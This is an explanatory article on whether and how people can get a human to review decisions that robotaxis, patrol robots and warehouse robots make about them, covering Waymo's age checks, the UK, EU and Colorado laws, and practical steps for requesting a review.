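# Human review of decisions robots make about people

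## What robots decide about people, and what counts as human review

Human review of a robot's decision means that a person reconsiders the decision at the request of whoever it was about, and has the power to change it. Robotaxis, patrol robots and other mobile machines now use cameras and software to judge such things as whether a passenger is old enough to ride or whether a man in a courtyard is trespassing. Some of these judgements are wrong. Few appeals against robots' decisions have been documented, so most of the evidence on how such reviews go comes from related fields, mainly fixed cameras, face matching and gig-work platforms, and applies only partly to robots.

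### The age checks in Waymo's cars

The age check in driverless taxis run by Waymo, Google's sister company, illustrates most of the problem. California's Public Utilities Commission, which authorises paid trips in driverless cars, does not let anyone under 18 ride in one alone, "regardless of whoever chartered the vehicle", so a parent cannot order one for a child travelling alone. In January 2026 newspapers described parents routinely doing this, and by March the Service Employees International Union had brought a complaint against Waymo before the Commission. A later filing in that case, by SEIU (2026), quotes Waymo's defence that it "employs reasonable measures to detect unaccompanied minors".

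Staff at the California Public Utilities Commission asked Waymo on 1 May what those measures were. The Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), which approved the company's updated passenger safety plan on 14 August, lists an age requirement for opening an account, "in-vehicle detection and intervention", enforcement of the terms of service, and a procedure for when staff identify a minor riding alone.

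Cameras in a Waymo's cabin flag riders who look too young, and a support agent then asks them their age during the trip. Many adults have received these calls. Motor1's *Woman Gets In A Waymo—Then The Car Starts Interrogating Her* mentions Seema Amble, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, who wondered on X whether she should feel flattered. Guessing Headlights' *Waymo Robotaxis Are Now Asking Riders To Prove Their Age*, a motoring site's summary of what riders told other outlets, adds a 35-year-old machine-learning engineer in San Francisco and a passenger with dwarfism whom the system reportedly misidentified as a child.

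Most of these riders seem to have treated the call as a joke or a compliment. But if the passenger with dwarfism was flagged because of his build, the same thing will probably happen on his future trips. The Commission requires driverless operators to make their safety measures accessible to passengers with disabilities, but its approval letter gives no error rate for the age detection, and these anecdotes are too few to estimate one.

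Meanwhile, Waymo is under pressure to do more checking. SEIU argue that the company could do more because it "can see inside the vehicles" and knows the account holder, the rider's appearance, the starting point and the destination. Software of this kind usually produces a score, and the operator sets the threshold above which the system treats a detection as real. Lowering the threshold catches more children but also produces more false positives, in which the software wrongly flags young-looking adults.

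### Robot decisions, access denials and safety flags

A robot decision is one that a machine makes about a person from its sensor data and acts on in the physical world. A bank's program that rejects a loan application does not count, because it has no sensors and takes no physical action. The affected person is the person the decision is about, whether or not they are a customer. The operator is the organisation that runs the robot, which may not be the company that built it or the owner of the site where it works.

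Access denials are robot decisions that keep a person out of a place, vehicle or service, or remove them from it. Waymo, for instance, allows at most four riders in a car and sometimes only three. According to Motor1's *How Do They Know?*, if the system flags a rider over a suspected violation, Waymo's support staff can watch the footage and sometimes end the trip. Among security robots, the clearest example comes from a mixed-use campus in Tempe, Arizona, where a patrol robot made by the Oregon company Daxbot ordered an onlooker to "leave the premises". 404 Media's *The Roboguard Revolution is Short-Circuiting* describes that incident and a one-month trial at San Antonio's airport in 2024, in which a robot from the security company Knightscope had trouble scanning badges. If such a robot controlled a staff door and turned away an employee whose badge it had misread, that would be an access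 denial at work, though the airport reported no such case.

A safety flag is a robot's record that a person did something dangerous or forbidden, which others may act on. One example is the alert that a Waymo passenger looks under age. In another, reported by 404 Media, three Daxbots in a parking garage in Salem, Oregon, recorded licence plates, photographed vehicles that broke the garage's rules and shared data with the police. A warehouse robot might similarly log a worker stepping into its lane, and a supervisor might read the log at the end of the week. The worker may not have noticed anything at the time. The harm from a safety flag can come days later, when someone who was not there acts with only the robot's record as evidence.

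One event can produce both. For example, a flag about a rider's age can lead to the ride being ended. A reviewer still has to treat the two separately, because restoring access does not delete the flag.

### From sensor to action

An age check has several steps in outline, and a mistake can enter at any of them. A sensor, here the cabin camera, captures an image. Detection finds a person in the image. Classification gives that person a label, such as "probably under 18", with a score that the system compares with its threshold. A rule then determines what action follows from the label, and the system carries it out, for example by alerting staff, playing a voice in the cabin or pulling the car over.

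The adult with dwarfism was misclassified. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor at George Mason University, told 404 Media that AI decision systems do well in narrow circumstances but can perform "miserably" outside the data they were trained on. One plausible cause of this error is that the person's body shape was rare in the training images, but nobody has published the cause.

Errors in the rule are easier to overlook. Waymo offers accounts for riders aged 13 to 17, linked to a guardian's, in eight areas, including Phoenix, Dallas and Miami, but not in California. A lone passenger correctly identified by camera as fifteen is therefore breaking the rule in San Francisco, but not in Phoenix if the teenager has such an account. A reviewer who checks only whether the age estimate was right would get the Phoenix case wrong. The rule may also change while the software is in use, since the California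 Commission is considering whether to modify its ban.

Some decisions depend on facts that a camera cannot supply. Waymo denies using facial recognition to identify passengers, according to Motor1. That protects riders' privacy, but it also means the software cannot match a young-looking passenger to the adult who opened the account. The account holder's recorded age therefore does not establish the passenger's age, and somebody has to ask the passenger.

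People can take part at several points in this chain. They write the rule and set the threshold long before anyone gets into the car. A remote operator, someone who watches, advises or speaks through a robot from elsewhere while it works, can step in during the action. A person can also check the classification before it has consequences, as in a patrol system that students designed at Carnegie Mellon University.

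Carnegie Mellon University's *System Summary* describes a security officer who supervises a patrol robot from a control centre. The system uses the robot's sensors and fixed towers around the site to look for anomalies, such as a person lying down, loitering or trespassing. When it finds one, it marks the location and immediately sends the robot there. As the robot arrives, the officer's screen switches to live video, and the officer clicks "Confirm" or "False". After clicking "Confirm", the officer takes over and notifies the police and the operations centre, while the robot stays and keeps streaming. Clicking "False" dismisses the alert, for example when it was triggered by people playing frisbee. In either case, the officer then clicks another button to send the robot back on patrol.

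This is a real check that would spare the frisbee players a visit from the police, but it has two limits. First, the robot has already driven up to people before the officer sees anything, so part of the action comes before the human judgement. Second, some relevant facts aren't visible on video. The officer can see a frisbee but not whether a man sitting on a wall has permission to be there, and the summary describes no step at which anybody asks him.

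### Involvement before the decision, intervention after it

The officer in that design takes part in the decision rather than reviewing it. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, distinguishes the two in its draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026, updated 31 March). "Human involvement" is the role people have while the decision is being made. "Human intervention" comes afterwards, when the affected person asks for it and a human looks at that particular decision and can change it. Human review, in the ordinary sense, means human intervention.

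The distinction matters legally because the UK right to demand intervention applies to decisions that are solely automated and have significant effects. A decision with meaningful human involvement does not count as solely automated, so an operator could argue that no review is due because an officer is at the screen. Much then depends on whether the officer judges each alert or merely clicks it through. People who supervise machines are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept an output they should question.

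Waymo's call to the rider has features of both. The agent hears the rider's side, as a reviewer should, but the rider did not ask for the call, and it comes before anyone has decided whether the trip goes on. On the regulator's terms, it is involvement. If the agent ends the trip and the rider later writes in to dispute that, whoever reads the message and can reverse the consequences is the reviewer.

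Neither role may be a token one, and the ICO gives tests for whether it is. The reviewer needs the discretion and authority to alter the decision, and enough training to understand what the system's outputs mean, its weaknesses and its risks, including bias. The operator has to hand over all the relevant data and the original facts that the system used. The reviewer must consider whatever the affected person submits in support of the challenge as well as the system's own data.

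These tests are quite demanding when applied to the age check. An agent who can apologise but cannot remove a mark from the account lacks the authority. An agent who has never learned that the software misjudges people of short stature lacks the training, even if they treat the rider kindly. An agent who sees the words "suspected minor" and no image lacks the data. An agent might also look at the image again, find that the rider does look young, and uphold the flag without looking at the passport the rider has sent in. That agent has ignored the only evidence that could settle the question.

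The ICO adds that spot checks do not meet the requirement because the affected person does not initiate them. An operator that samples a hundred flags a month may learn a lot about its software, but the sampling does not count as a review of anyone's case. The ICO also asks operators to record how the human reviewed the decision and to monitor the results over time, because the system may be at fault if reviewers regularly change decisions that people challenge.

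The list does not require the reviewer to be new to the case. That is understandable for the decisions the regulator has in mind, because no human made the first decision. But where an agent or officer has already confirmed a robot's flag, a review by the same person would meet all four tests as written, even though that person would have to find fault with their own judgement.

### What a physical setting changes

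The ICO use a loan as the example in their guidance, and allow an organisation up to a month to act on an ordinary request. A refused borrower can wait that long, though the delay does them some harm, but a robot's decision has usually taken full effect within minutes.

In July 2026, police in San Mateo, California, received a report that someone was firing a "firearm" from a moving Waymo and that the occupants might be intoxicated. According to FindLaw, Waymo's remote operators then disabled the car and routed it to a nearby parking lot, where officers carried out a high-risk stop with guns drawn and detained the teenagers inside. The shots were apparently beads, since the union's filing, citing press coverage from the previous weeks, describes minors shooting beads from the windows of a moving Waymo. The Next Web (2026) cites a local report that the Waymo employee monitoring the car had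 told the teenagers it had mechanical trouble, apparently to keep them there until the police came.

People rather than software seem to have taken the main steps in San Mateo, and the police were pleased with the outcome, so this is not a clear case of machine error. It does show what a flag can lead to when the machine that carries the cameras also carries the passengers. A later review cannot undo a stop at gunpoint, but it can still change the entry on the account, the description passed to the police, and the penalty. In San Mateo, the police were still reviewing video from inside the car while possible charges, such as underage drinking, were pending.

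A robot's decision also depends on a scene that is gone by the time anyone reviews it. A loan officer can reread an application, but a reviewer cannot go back to see the light in a car's cabin or how a passenger was slumped in the seat, and has to rely on what the car recorded. Waymo's *Fully autonomous FAQs* state that the company records no audio in the car unless the rider speaks to support, so a remark that would explain what the camera saw may be recorded only if the rider made it to a support agent.

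Finally, the affected person may be a stranger. A Waymo rider at least has an account, and the company can reach the rider through the car itself. The frisbee players on the lawn have no contract with anyone, and neither did the man in Tempe. He would have had to work out whether to complain to the campus or to the robot's maker, neither of which answered reporters' questions about the contract. Waymo provides a request form for people in the UK who think its cars' external cameras may have filmed them. The company promises a blurred video of about 30 seconds, but needs the precise place, date and time to find it. The form is some help to a passer-by who saw the car and noted the time, but someone who never learned that a robot had flagged them has no reason to fill it in.

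## Who has a right to human review

In the UK and the EU, people can ask a human to review certain automated decisions, and a similar law takes effect in Colorado in January 2027. None of these laws is specific to robots. The usual examples are loans, jobs and benefits, and someone a robot has turned away or reported must meet the same conditions for a review as someone refused a loan.

Many people who claim a right to human review of a robot's decision will fail. A passer-by whom a security robot has reported for trespassing has almost no claim to a review anywhere. A rider locked out of a robotaxi service, or a worker whom a warehouse robot has flagged for stepping into its lane, may have one, depending on where they live and how involved a human was in the decision.

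### The UK tests

The UK rules are in Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR, the country's main data protection law. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced the old Article 22 with these articles. They took effect on 5 February 2026, according to the lawyer Amanda Leiu's *Automated decision-making* (2026). They are not retroactive, according to Emma Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, so someone suspended in January 2026 has to rely on the old article.

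The best guide to what the tests mean is the 31 March draft guidance from the regulator, the ICO. It appears to still be a draft. The consultation ran until 29 May, and in June the ICO's landing page for the guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), still listed a final version as forthcoming. The ICO may therefore change its interpretations, and a court could disagree with them either way.

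A claimant first needs a decision about them that uses their personal data. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) defines a decision broadly, as any outcome of analysis that may influence what someone does next or engage a person's rights. It excludes systems that merely apply a rule a human has already set, such as a payment system that rejects a type of card the business does not take. An estimate of a rider's age from a camera image counts as a decision, because the software evaluates the person. A robot that admits anyone with a valid badge at a staff door is a harder case, because it only applies a fixed rule. If it misreads an employee's valid badge, the operator might tell her that there was no "decision" to review. That would be a poor reason to refuse her a review, but the draft does not rule it out.

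The decision must also be significant, meaning that it has a legal or similarly serious effect. Fines and refused permits have legal effects. For other decisions, the ICO suggests considering the consequences for a person's money, job, health, education, housing, reputation and access to essential services, among other things. Freezing a bank account can therefore count as significant, though recommending a film usually doesn't. The same decision may be trivial for most people but serious for a child or someone else at risk. If an organisation cannot confidently identify those people, the ICO advises applying the safeguards to everyone. Robot operators have good reason to follow this advice, since they often know very little about the people their robots encounter.

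The decision must also be solely automated, meaning that no human had a meaningful part in it. To count, someone must have looked at the case before the decision took effect, while they could still change it. Engineers who designed the system and clerks who only typed in the data do not count. The Act also requires anyone judging whether a human's part was meaningful to consider how far the decision rests on profiling, the automated evaluation of someone's characteristics or behaviour.

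An operator's description of its system does not determine whether people have a right to human review. Between March 2025 and January 2026, the ICO gathered evidence from more than 30 employers about their recruitment tools. According to Inside Privacy, the law firm Covington's blog, many of them described the tools as decision support, although there was often no meaningful human involvement in practice. An operator that describes its robot as "assisting" its guards may be making the same mistake.

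These Articles do not apply to account suspensions if a competent agent checks every one, as with the officer at the patrol robot's screen. A person has then judged the suspended rider's case once, but the rider may have had no chance to respond to that judgement.

Finally, some decisions are off limits to machines. Until February, UK law banned solely automated decisions with significant effects and allowed narrow exceptions. Erskine-Fox describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". Two bans remain:

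- **Special category data.** This includes information about health or ethnic origin, and biometric data used to identify someone. A machine may not make a significant decision with such data on its own unless the person has explicitly consented, or there is a substantial public interest and either a contract or the law requires the decision (legal authorisation is also enough).
- **Recognised legitimate interests.** These are purposes that the law has approved in advance, and an organisation that relies on one need not weigh its own interests against the person's. In exchange, it may not leave significant decisions to a machine.

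The second ban could apply to Waymo. In its privacy policy of 25 August 2026, Waymo (2026) relies on recognised legitimate interests in the UK when it needs personal data to prevent, detect or investigate a crime. Suppose software decided from cabin video that a rider had committed a crime, and closed the rider's account without anyone checking. If the closure was significant and Waymo relied on that legal basis, the closure would be unlawful. The rider could then argue that the software should never have made the decision, which is a stronger complaint than asking for a human to review it.

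Someone who passes the tests is entitled to information about the decision, a chance to make representations, human intervention, and a way to contest the outcome. Ministers can change much of this through regulations that Parliament must approve. For example, they can declare whether a given kind of human involvement is meaningful, or that a type of decision is significant.

Police forces have their own version of the rules, which could matter once a security robot's footage reaches them. A force may withhold the safeguards where it needs to, for instance to protect an investigation. It must then reconsider the decision itself as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. A suspect might therefore get a review without asking for one, or even knowing that a decision had been made.

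### The EU's three laws

The EU has kept the older model in Article 22 of its GDPR, which gives people the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (Virginia Law Review, 2020), Aziz Huq describes this as "an opt-out of quite general scope". The right has exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision.

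A robotaxi company would probably rely on its contract with the rider, who would then have much the same rights as in the UK. The section of Waymo's policy for people in Europe lists several rights, including the rights to access, delete and correct their data, but does not mention human intervention. Riders have that right even if the company does not list it, but someone who reads only the policy would not learn about it. The same policy goes slightly further for residents of Quebec, since Waymo promises to tell them when it has made a decision about them using only automated processing.

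The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation. Under Article 86, a person can ask an organisation what part a "high-risk" AI system played in a decision that seriously affected them, and what the main elements of the decision were. The explanation can help them write a good appeal, but the article doesn't require the organisation to reconsider its decision.

It is also unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026. According to the legal briefing *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the provisions it did not postpone began to apply on 2 August. Article 86 seems to be one of them, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for those systems now start later. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems in listed fields, such as employment and biometrics,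 and 2 August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products. Until then, an operator could plausibly argue that its system does not yet count as high-risk and that it therefore owes no explanation.

Even after those dates, an AI system will not be high-risk merely because it operates in a listed field, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) still contains the clause that leaves data protection law unaffected, so a person can use Article 22 of the GDPR without waiting for the AI Act.

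People who work through apps have the strongest right to review. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), usually called the Platform Work Directive, covers couriers, drivers and others whose work a digital platform organises at a customer's request. It goes further than the GDPR in several ways. A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account. Workers can get an explanation from a trained contact person for any decision an automated system has taken "or supported", even if a manager gave the final approval. If a worker challenges a decision, the platform must reply in writing, within two weeks according to the National Law Review.

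The directive also requires platforms to give the people who oversee the system the authority to override automated decisions, and forbids platforms from dismissing or disciplining them for doing so. Neither the UK Act nor Colorado's has anything similar, even though reviewers who fear for their jobs have an obvious reason to uphold automated decisions.

The directive's rules on algorithms cover people without an employment contract, but on the National Law Review's reading, the duties to explain don't apply to independent contractors. The size of this gap will depend on how many couriers still count as contractors once the directive's presumption of employment applies.

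Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the Platform Work Directive into national law, and several were running late. In August, Anna Szabová (2026) described progress across the EU as slow in *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive* and expected the main Czech provisions on 1 January 2027. Germany was still drafting its law in May, according to DLA Piper's *Germany moves forward on transposing the Platform Work Directive (update)* (2026). An EU directive binds governments, so a courier in a country that has missed the deadline generally cannot enforce it against a private platform.

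### Colorado's law and Waymo's terms

The United States has no general federal right to human review. The most relevant state law is the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which Governor Jared Polis signed on 14 May 2026. It replaced a 2024 AI act that had never taken effect. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026), the new law applies to decisions from 1 January 2027, unless a pending lawsuit by the AI company x.AI delays it.

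Colorado's tests differ from the UK's in two ways that matter for robots. The first is the range of subjects. The law covers education, employment, housing, finance, insurance, health care, and essential government services and benefits, but not transport or private security. A rider banned from a robotaxi service therefore cannot use this law, however serious the consequences, unless the ban amounts to a decision in one of the listed fields.

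The other difference, which favours the claimant, is that Colorado does not require the machine to have decided alone. Its output need only have "materially influenced" the decision, meaning it was more than a trivial factor and affected the outcome. If a supervisor reads a robot's report and then dismisses someone, the dismissal would meet that test, whereas in the UK the supervisor's involvement might end the claim.

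Under the law's definition of a meaningful review, the reviewer needs much the same training, authority and knowledge of the system as the ICO requires, but the definition is more specific about evidence. The reviewer must consider the relevant primary evidence available and must not "default to the system output". In a robot case, primary evidence would presumably mean the recording, so a manager who read only the robot's summary would not meet the requirement.

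But the right is weaker than this definition suggests. A company must offer the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". If it refuses, the affected person cannot sue under the Act. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, and in most cases must first give the company 60 days to fix the problem. The person may also ask the company to correct wrong data, but it does not have to correct "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations". An employer could perhaps describe a robot's safety flag as a score and keep it on file after reversing the dismissal it led to. The attorney general has until 1 January 2027 to adopt rules that may settle some of these questions.

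Where no such law applies, the contract governs, and Waymo's is one-sided. Waymo (2023) reserves the right, in its terms of service dated 25 October 2023, to suspend or terminate anyone's use of the service, temporarily or permanently, "without notice and in our sole discretion". The company need only "believe" that the rider has broken the terms, and the terms do not promise an appeal to a human. They also send most disputes to individual arbitration and rule out class actions, so adults whom the age check had wrongly locked out could not easily bring a case together.

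Companies commonly write terms like these, and Waymo may well treat riders better than it has to. Its support staff can talk to a rider and presumably restore an account, but they don't have to. Waymo's privacy policy gives residents of some US states, including California, rights to see and correct their data. Those residents could use these rights to correct a wrong age on an account, but the correction would not oblige anyone to reconsider the suspension.

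### The rider, the passer-by and the worker

Suppose the rider is an adult whose account a robotaxi company has closed because its cameras repeatedly took him for a child riding alone. In the UK, he can show that there was a decision. If no agent looked at his case before the account closed, the decision was also solely automated. It is harder for him to show that the effect was significant, because losing one taxi service in a city full of taxis is probably too minor. The loss is much more serious for someone who cannot drive and depends on that service to get to work or to hospital. On the ICO's advice, an operator that does not know which of its riders depend on it in this way should offer all of them a review.

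In the EU his position is similar. In Colorado he has no claim, and under Waymo's American terms any review is up to the company. If an agent had checked the video before closing his account, he would probably have no UK claim either, even if the agent had misjudged his age.

The passer-by is worse off. Suppose a patrol robot sees him sitting on a wall and marks him as a trespasser. A guard then watches the video, agrees, and calls the police, who escort him away and put his name on a list. The guard and the police took the most harmful steps. The robot's flag was fully automatic, but it had little effect until a human acted on it. No step was therefore both fully automated and significant, as the tests require.

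His case would be stronger if the robot had ordered him off the premises and reported him directly to the police, with no guard involved, because that might count as a solely automated decision. He would still have to show that a police visit or an entry on a list affected him seriously enough, and damage to his reputation might help show this. He would also have to identify the operator and prove that he was the man on the wall. Colorado's law does not help him because its list does not include private security. Even where he has no right to a review, UK and EU data protection law would normally let him ask for a copy of the footage and ask to have false information about him corrected.

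Whether a worker has a right to human review depends heavily on where she works and on her contract. Suppose a warehouse robot has logged her three times for stepping into its lane, and her supervisor has given her a formal warning. The ICO gives a similar example, in which an automated clocking-in system records that an employee has repeatedly been late, and an HR manager reviews the data and issues a warning. The ICO concludes that this decision has meaningful human involvement. The warehouse worker would therefore have no right to human intervention under Article 22C, provided that her supervisor actually reviewed the data and did not simply pass on what the robot had logged.

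Her situation is different if the flags directly determine her pay. In another of the ICO's examples, software sets a factory worker's pay for each shift based on predicted productivity, and nobody checks the result. That is a solely automated decision with a significant effect. A warehouse that automatically cut bonuses after three safety flags would be making the same kind of decision.

The Platform Work Directive covers even decisions that a machine merely supports, but it does not protect a warehouse worker employed in the ordinary way, because her employer is not a digital labour platform. The German government does not plan to extend the rules beyond platform work. If a robot's flag led to a suspension, a courier who collects parcels from the warehouse through an app could get a written explanation and a review, but the employee who packed them could not.

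Colorado's rule is almost the opposite. Its law counts employees as consumers and covers job decisions, but only where there is or may be an employer–employee relationship, so an independent courier may not be covered. The packer is covered if the flags lead to her dismissal or a material pay cut. A warning alone probably is not an "adverse outcome" under the Act, and neither is a change in her route through the warehouse, since the law exempts routine scheduling and workflow management. She would still benefit from keeping a record of the warning, because it may become the reason for a later dismissal that does qualify.

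An operator can offer more than any of these laws requires. One that runs robots in several countries may find it simpler to give everyone the same review than to work out whether each flagged person has a right to it.

### Arguments for and against the right

Governments have been quick to endorse the idea in principle. *The right to human decision*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, lists the African Union, Canada, China, the EU, the United Arab Emirates, the United States and Uruguay among the idea's supporters. The paper distinguishes three versions. The first lets a person contest a machine's decision before a human reviewer, the second lets a person opt out and have a human decide from the start, and the third bars machines from some decisions altogether.

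A right to opt out of decisions made by robots does not work well. A rider can avoid a driverless taxi only by taking another kind of taxi, and a passer-by has no say in whether a person or a machine patrols a courtyard. Banning robots from certain decisions would also take away their benefits from people who have no complaint. A right to contest a decision keeps the robot in use and helps the people it has judged wrongly, which is why most of the laws above take that form.

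The usual moral argument for the right is about dignity. *Personal Data as a Human Right* (2026) argues that humans should keep the final say, or at least the power of review, over decisions that affect people's liberty or opportunities in life, such as those about credit, employment, criminal justice and access to essential services. On this view, a person is owed an answer from someone who can understand their situation, even if the machine's answer is correct.

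The dignity argument supports only a right to careful review, because involving a human does not guarantee respect. A tired agent who clicks "uphold" forty times an hour shows a rider no more respect than the software did. The argument is also stronger for a worker who loses her job than for a rider who has to book another car, so it cannot justify a review of every robot decision.

Huq rejects a general right to a human decision. He considers four possible grounds for one and finds that none justifies it: that human decisions are more accurate, that people have an interest in taking part and receiving reasons, that machines fail to treat cases individually or to give proper reasons, and that automation harms society more widely. On accuracy, he gives the example of Flint, Michigan, which stopped using a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes in 2018, under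 pressure from residents. The people who then made the decisions found far fewer defective pipes.

Huq would usually give people a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", enforceable in court, instead of a right to a human decision. A system is well calibrated when its scores match reality. If it gives a large group of riders an 80% chance of being under 18, about 80% of them should be under 18. If Waymo's software is badly calibrated for people of short stature, fixing it would help the passenger with dwarfism whom it reportedly took for a child. It would spare him the same mistake on future trips, whereas appeals could only correct each mistake after it happened.

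But calibration doesn't help the adults who make up the other 20%. The system is wrong about each of them even when it works as intended, so somebody has to look at their passports. Huq himself retells a similar case from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. An Arkansas woman, Catherine Taylor, was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check flagged her in error, and the mistake came to light only when "one conscientious human being" took the trouble to look into it.

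Huq's argument also applies less well to robots. He writes mainly about state decisions, such as those on welfare and bail, which are made in large numbers and with plenty of past data to learn from. A patrol robot may meet a situation that its training data hardly covered, and only the affected person may be able to supply the deciding fact, such as that they have permission to sit on the wall. Huq's strongest objections are to having humans decide in place of machines. They apply less to letting a human correct a machine afterwards, and he suggests that claims to a human decision are really about when a human becomes involved.

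Cost is a more practical objection. Companies automate partly to avoid paying people to look at each case, and a right to review brings some of that expense back. But only people who think the machine was wrong have much reason to appeal, so the expense should be highest for operators whose robots make many mistakes. Colorado's "commercially reasonable" limit is an attempt at a compromise. Its weakness is that the company is the first to judge what is reasonable, and the person it has refused cannot challenge that judgement in court.

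The line between a human decision and a machine's is not always clear, a problem that the ICML paper raises and that will probably get worse. The UK test depends on that line, as the cases of the passer-by and the worker above show. One answer is a right to review that doesn't depend on who decided. Colorado's test is whether the machine's output influenced the result, and the Platform Work Directive's is whether an automated system supported it. *Data Justice in Practice* (2022), a guide for developers, similarly proposes a right to human review of decisions "informed and/or made by an AI system". Under such a rule, the passer-by could ask for a review of the guard's decision as well as the robot's flag, and the guard's employer could no longer refuse on the ground that a human had already been involved.

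## Asking for a review and keeping the records from being deleted

Someone who wants a human to reconsider a robot's decision has five things to do: find out that a machine made it, note which robot it was and when, work out which organisation is responsible, ask that organisation for a review, and ask it to keep the records. They should ask for the records to be kept without waiting to finish the other steps, because some robots overwrite their video within a month and others discard images almost at once. If they are still unsure who is responsible, they can send a short request to the most likely organisation on the first day.

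### What the operator should tell people

A UK organisation that makes a solely automated decision with a significant effect on someone must tell that person about it. Under the ICO's draft guidance, the organisation should state the outcome and its actual impact on the person, the factors that contributed to it, whether it used profiling, and whether data from another organisation influenced it. Repeating the general privacy notice is not enough. The organisation must also explain how to challenge the decision, and should do so when it announces the decision.

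A usable notice to a robotaxi rider could be short: "On 3 June at 9.40 pm, software in our car estimated from cabin video that you were under 18. No member of staff checked this. We have closed your account. We used the video and the age on your account, and no data from other companies. To challenge this, reply with proof of your age." The rider would then know that he needs his passport and where to send it. By contrast, the patrol robot that ordered an onlooker in Tempe to "leave the premises" gave him only the outcome.

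Details of the alleged incident matter a great deal when the accused person was not there. In October 2026, TechRadar's *‘Shaking from head to toe’* described shoppers in Britain whom stores had wrongly accused after using face-matching software. The stores used fixed cameras, so the cases are only a comparison, but a robot could carry the same software. Staff at a Budgens accused one woman of stealing "loads of meat" the week before and told her to leave, though she and her husband had not been to the shop for months. If the shop had given her the date and time of the theft, she could have tried to show where she was.

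Managers at a Home Bargains ordered out a man who had come in for vitamins. According to Tech Times UK's *'I Was Scared To Go Into a Shop'* (2026), which summarises the TechRadar investigation, he and his wife seemingly had no chance to dispute the accusation. TechRadar also visited a Sainsbury's and found security staff knew little about how the system worked. The shop had put up signs with QR codes, but people who attended a meeting in Parliament about such cases said the signs gave them too little information once a dispute arose.

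Many people will get no notice, because the UK duty to notify doesn't cover decisions in which a human had a meaningful part. They can still ask whether software flagged them and whether anyone checked the flag before acting on it. The answers largely determine which of the rights in the previous section they have.

### Which robot, and when

The affected person should write down the exact place and the time to the minute, and photograph the robot, its fleet number and any code printed on it. Riders can usually find the trip in the app. A passer-by may have to work out the time from a phone call, a card payment or a message.

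People can easily get the date of an incident wrong, and an operator searching for video from the wrong day would find nothing. In November 2026, a Waymo passenger in San Francisco found a loaded pistol in the car, and the police came to collect it. *Waymo Is Trying To Find Whoever Left a Loaded Gun* (Gault, 2026) cites police records that date the incident to 24 November, while *Waymo Passenger Finds Loaded Handgun Riding Shotgun In Autonomous Taxi* (Paoletto) quotes a police statement to Newsweek that gives 17 November.

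### Finding the responsible organisation

Several organisations may be responsible for parts of a robot's decision. The operator usually acts on the robot's output, but the site owner may have set the rule about who can be in the courtyard after dark. The maker wrote the software and may keep logs. Another company may have supplied data, such as a list of banned people. Any of them may be able to say truthfully that another organisation made the mistake.

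Warren Rajah had this problem in January 2026, again with fixed cameras. Pavlyuk's BBC report, *Sainsbury's ejects man misidentified as offender*, describes how three staff approached him in a London Sainsbury's. One looked back and forth between him and a phone, and they told him to leave. When he asked why, they directed him to a poster and told him to contact Facewatch, which supplies the face matching. Facewatch replied that he was not on its database and that it had played no part in the incident. It sent him back to Sainsbury's, which apologised and offered him a £75 voucher. The Independent's *Sainsbury's shopper felt like a 'criminal' after facial recognition error* adds that the listed offender staff had confused him with was in the shop at the same time.

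Facewatch cleared Rajah but could not explain what had happened to him. The alert was about somebody else, so Facewatch had no record of Rajah, and any evidence of the mistake was in the shop. Pavlyuk also mentions Byron Long, whom staff at a B&M store in Cardiff wrongly put on their Facewatch watchlist. An apology from the shop would not have been enough for him, because an entry on the list can trigger alerts at other retailers nearby.

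At the meeting in Parliament, the MP Allison Gardner asked whether one case came from a glitch in the algorithm, an honest mistake by a shop worker or something else. A shopper cannot be expected to know the cause, so the practical course is to write to whichever organisation turned them away or reported them, and to ask it to forward the request and name everyone else who holds records.

Working out whom to contact is fairly simple with robotaxis, because Waymo runs its own cars. Its privacy policy names Waymo LLC as the controller, the organisation legally responsible for the data, in the UK. In Germany, a local subsidiary shares that role for most purposes. It is harder when one company makes a robot and another operates it. According to Boston Dynamics' *Spot Privacy Notice*, service logs from its four-legged robot can go to the company, which deletes them six months after upload if it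 no longer needs them. Boston Dynamics may therefore still have a log that the operator has lost.

### Reaching someone who can act

Riders can reach a human most easily, by pressing a button in the car. Stefano Scalia, the passenger who found the pistol, pressed it. By his account, quoted in KQED's *Waymo Says It’s Reviewing Customer Service After Passenger Finds Loaded Gun*, the agent told him that Waymo did not allow weapons in the car, implying that the gun was his. He pleaded to speak to someone more senior, and that person proposed telling the police that he was "in a Waymo in north beach with a gun". Scalia got out and called 911 himself to explain that he was unarmed and that the gun was still in the car.

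Waymo told KQED that its specialist had assured Scalia he was innocent and had given the police the correct story. In the dispatch recording Gault describes, the police heard that the rider had found the gun on the seat, though the dispatcher could have learned this from Scalia's own call. Waymo said it was reviewing its customer service.

The car's software apparently never reacted to the gun. A human agent implied that it was Scalia's, so this was not a robot's decision. But a rider who disputes a safety flag may have to start with the same button, and may reach an agent who assumes the rider is at fault. Scalia was right to ask for someone more senior and to correct the wording before it reached the police. A rider in his position should also ask the agent to keep the cabin video and the recording of the call, which may be the only sound recorded during the trip.

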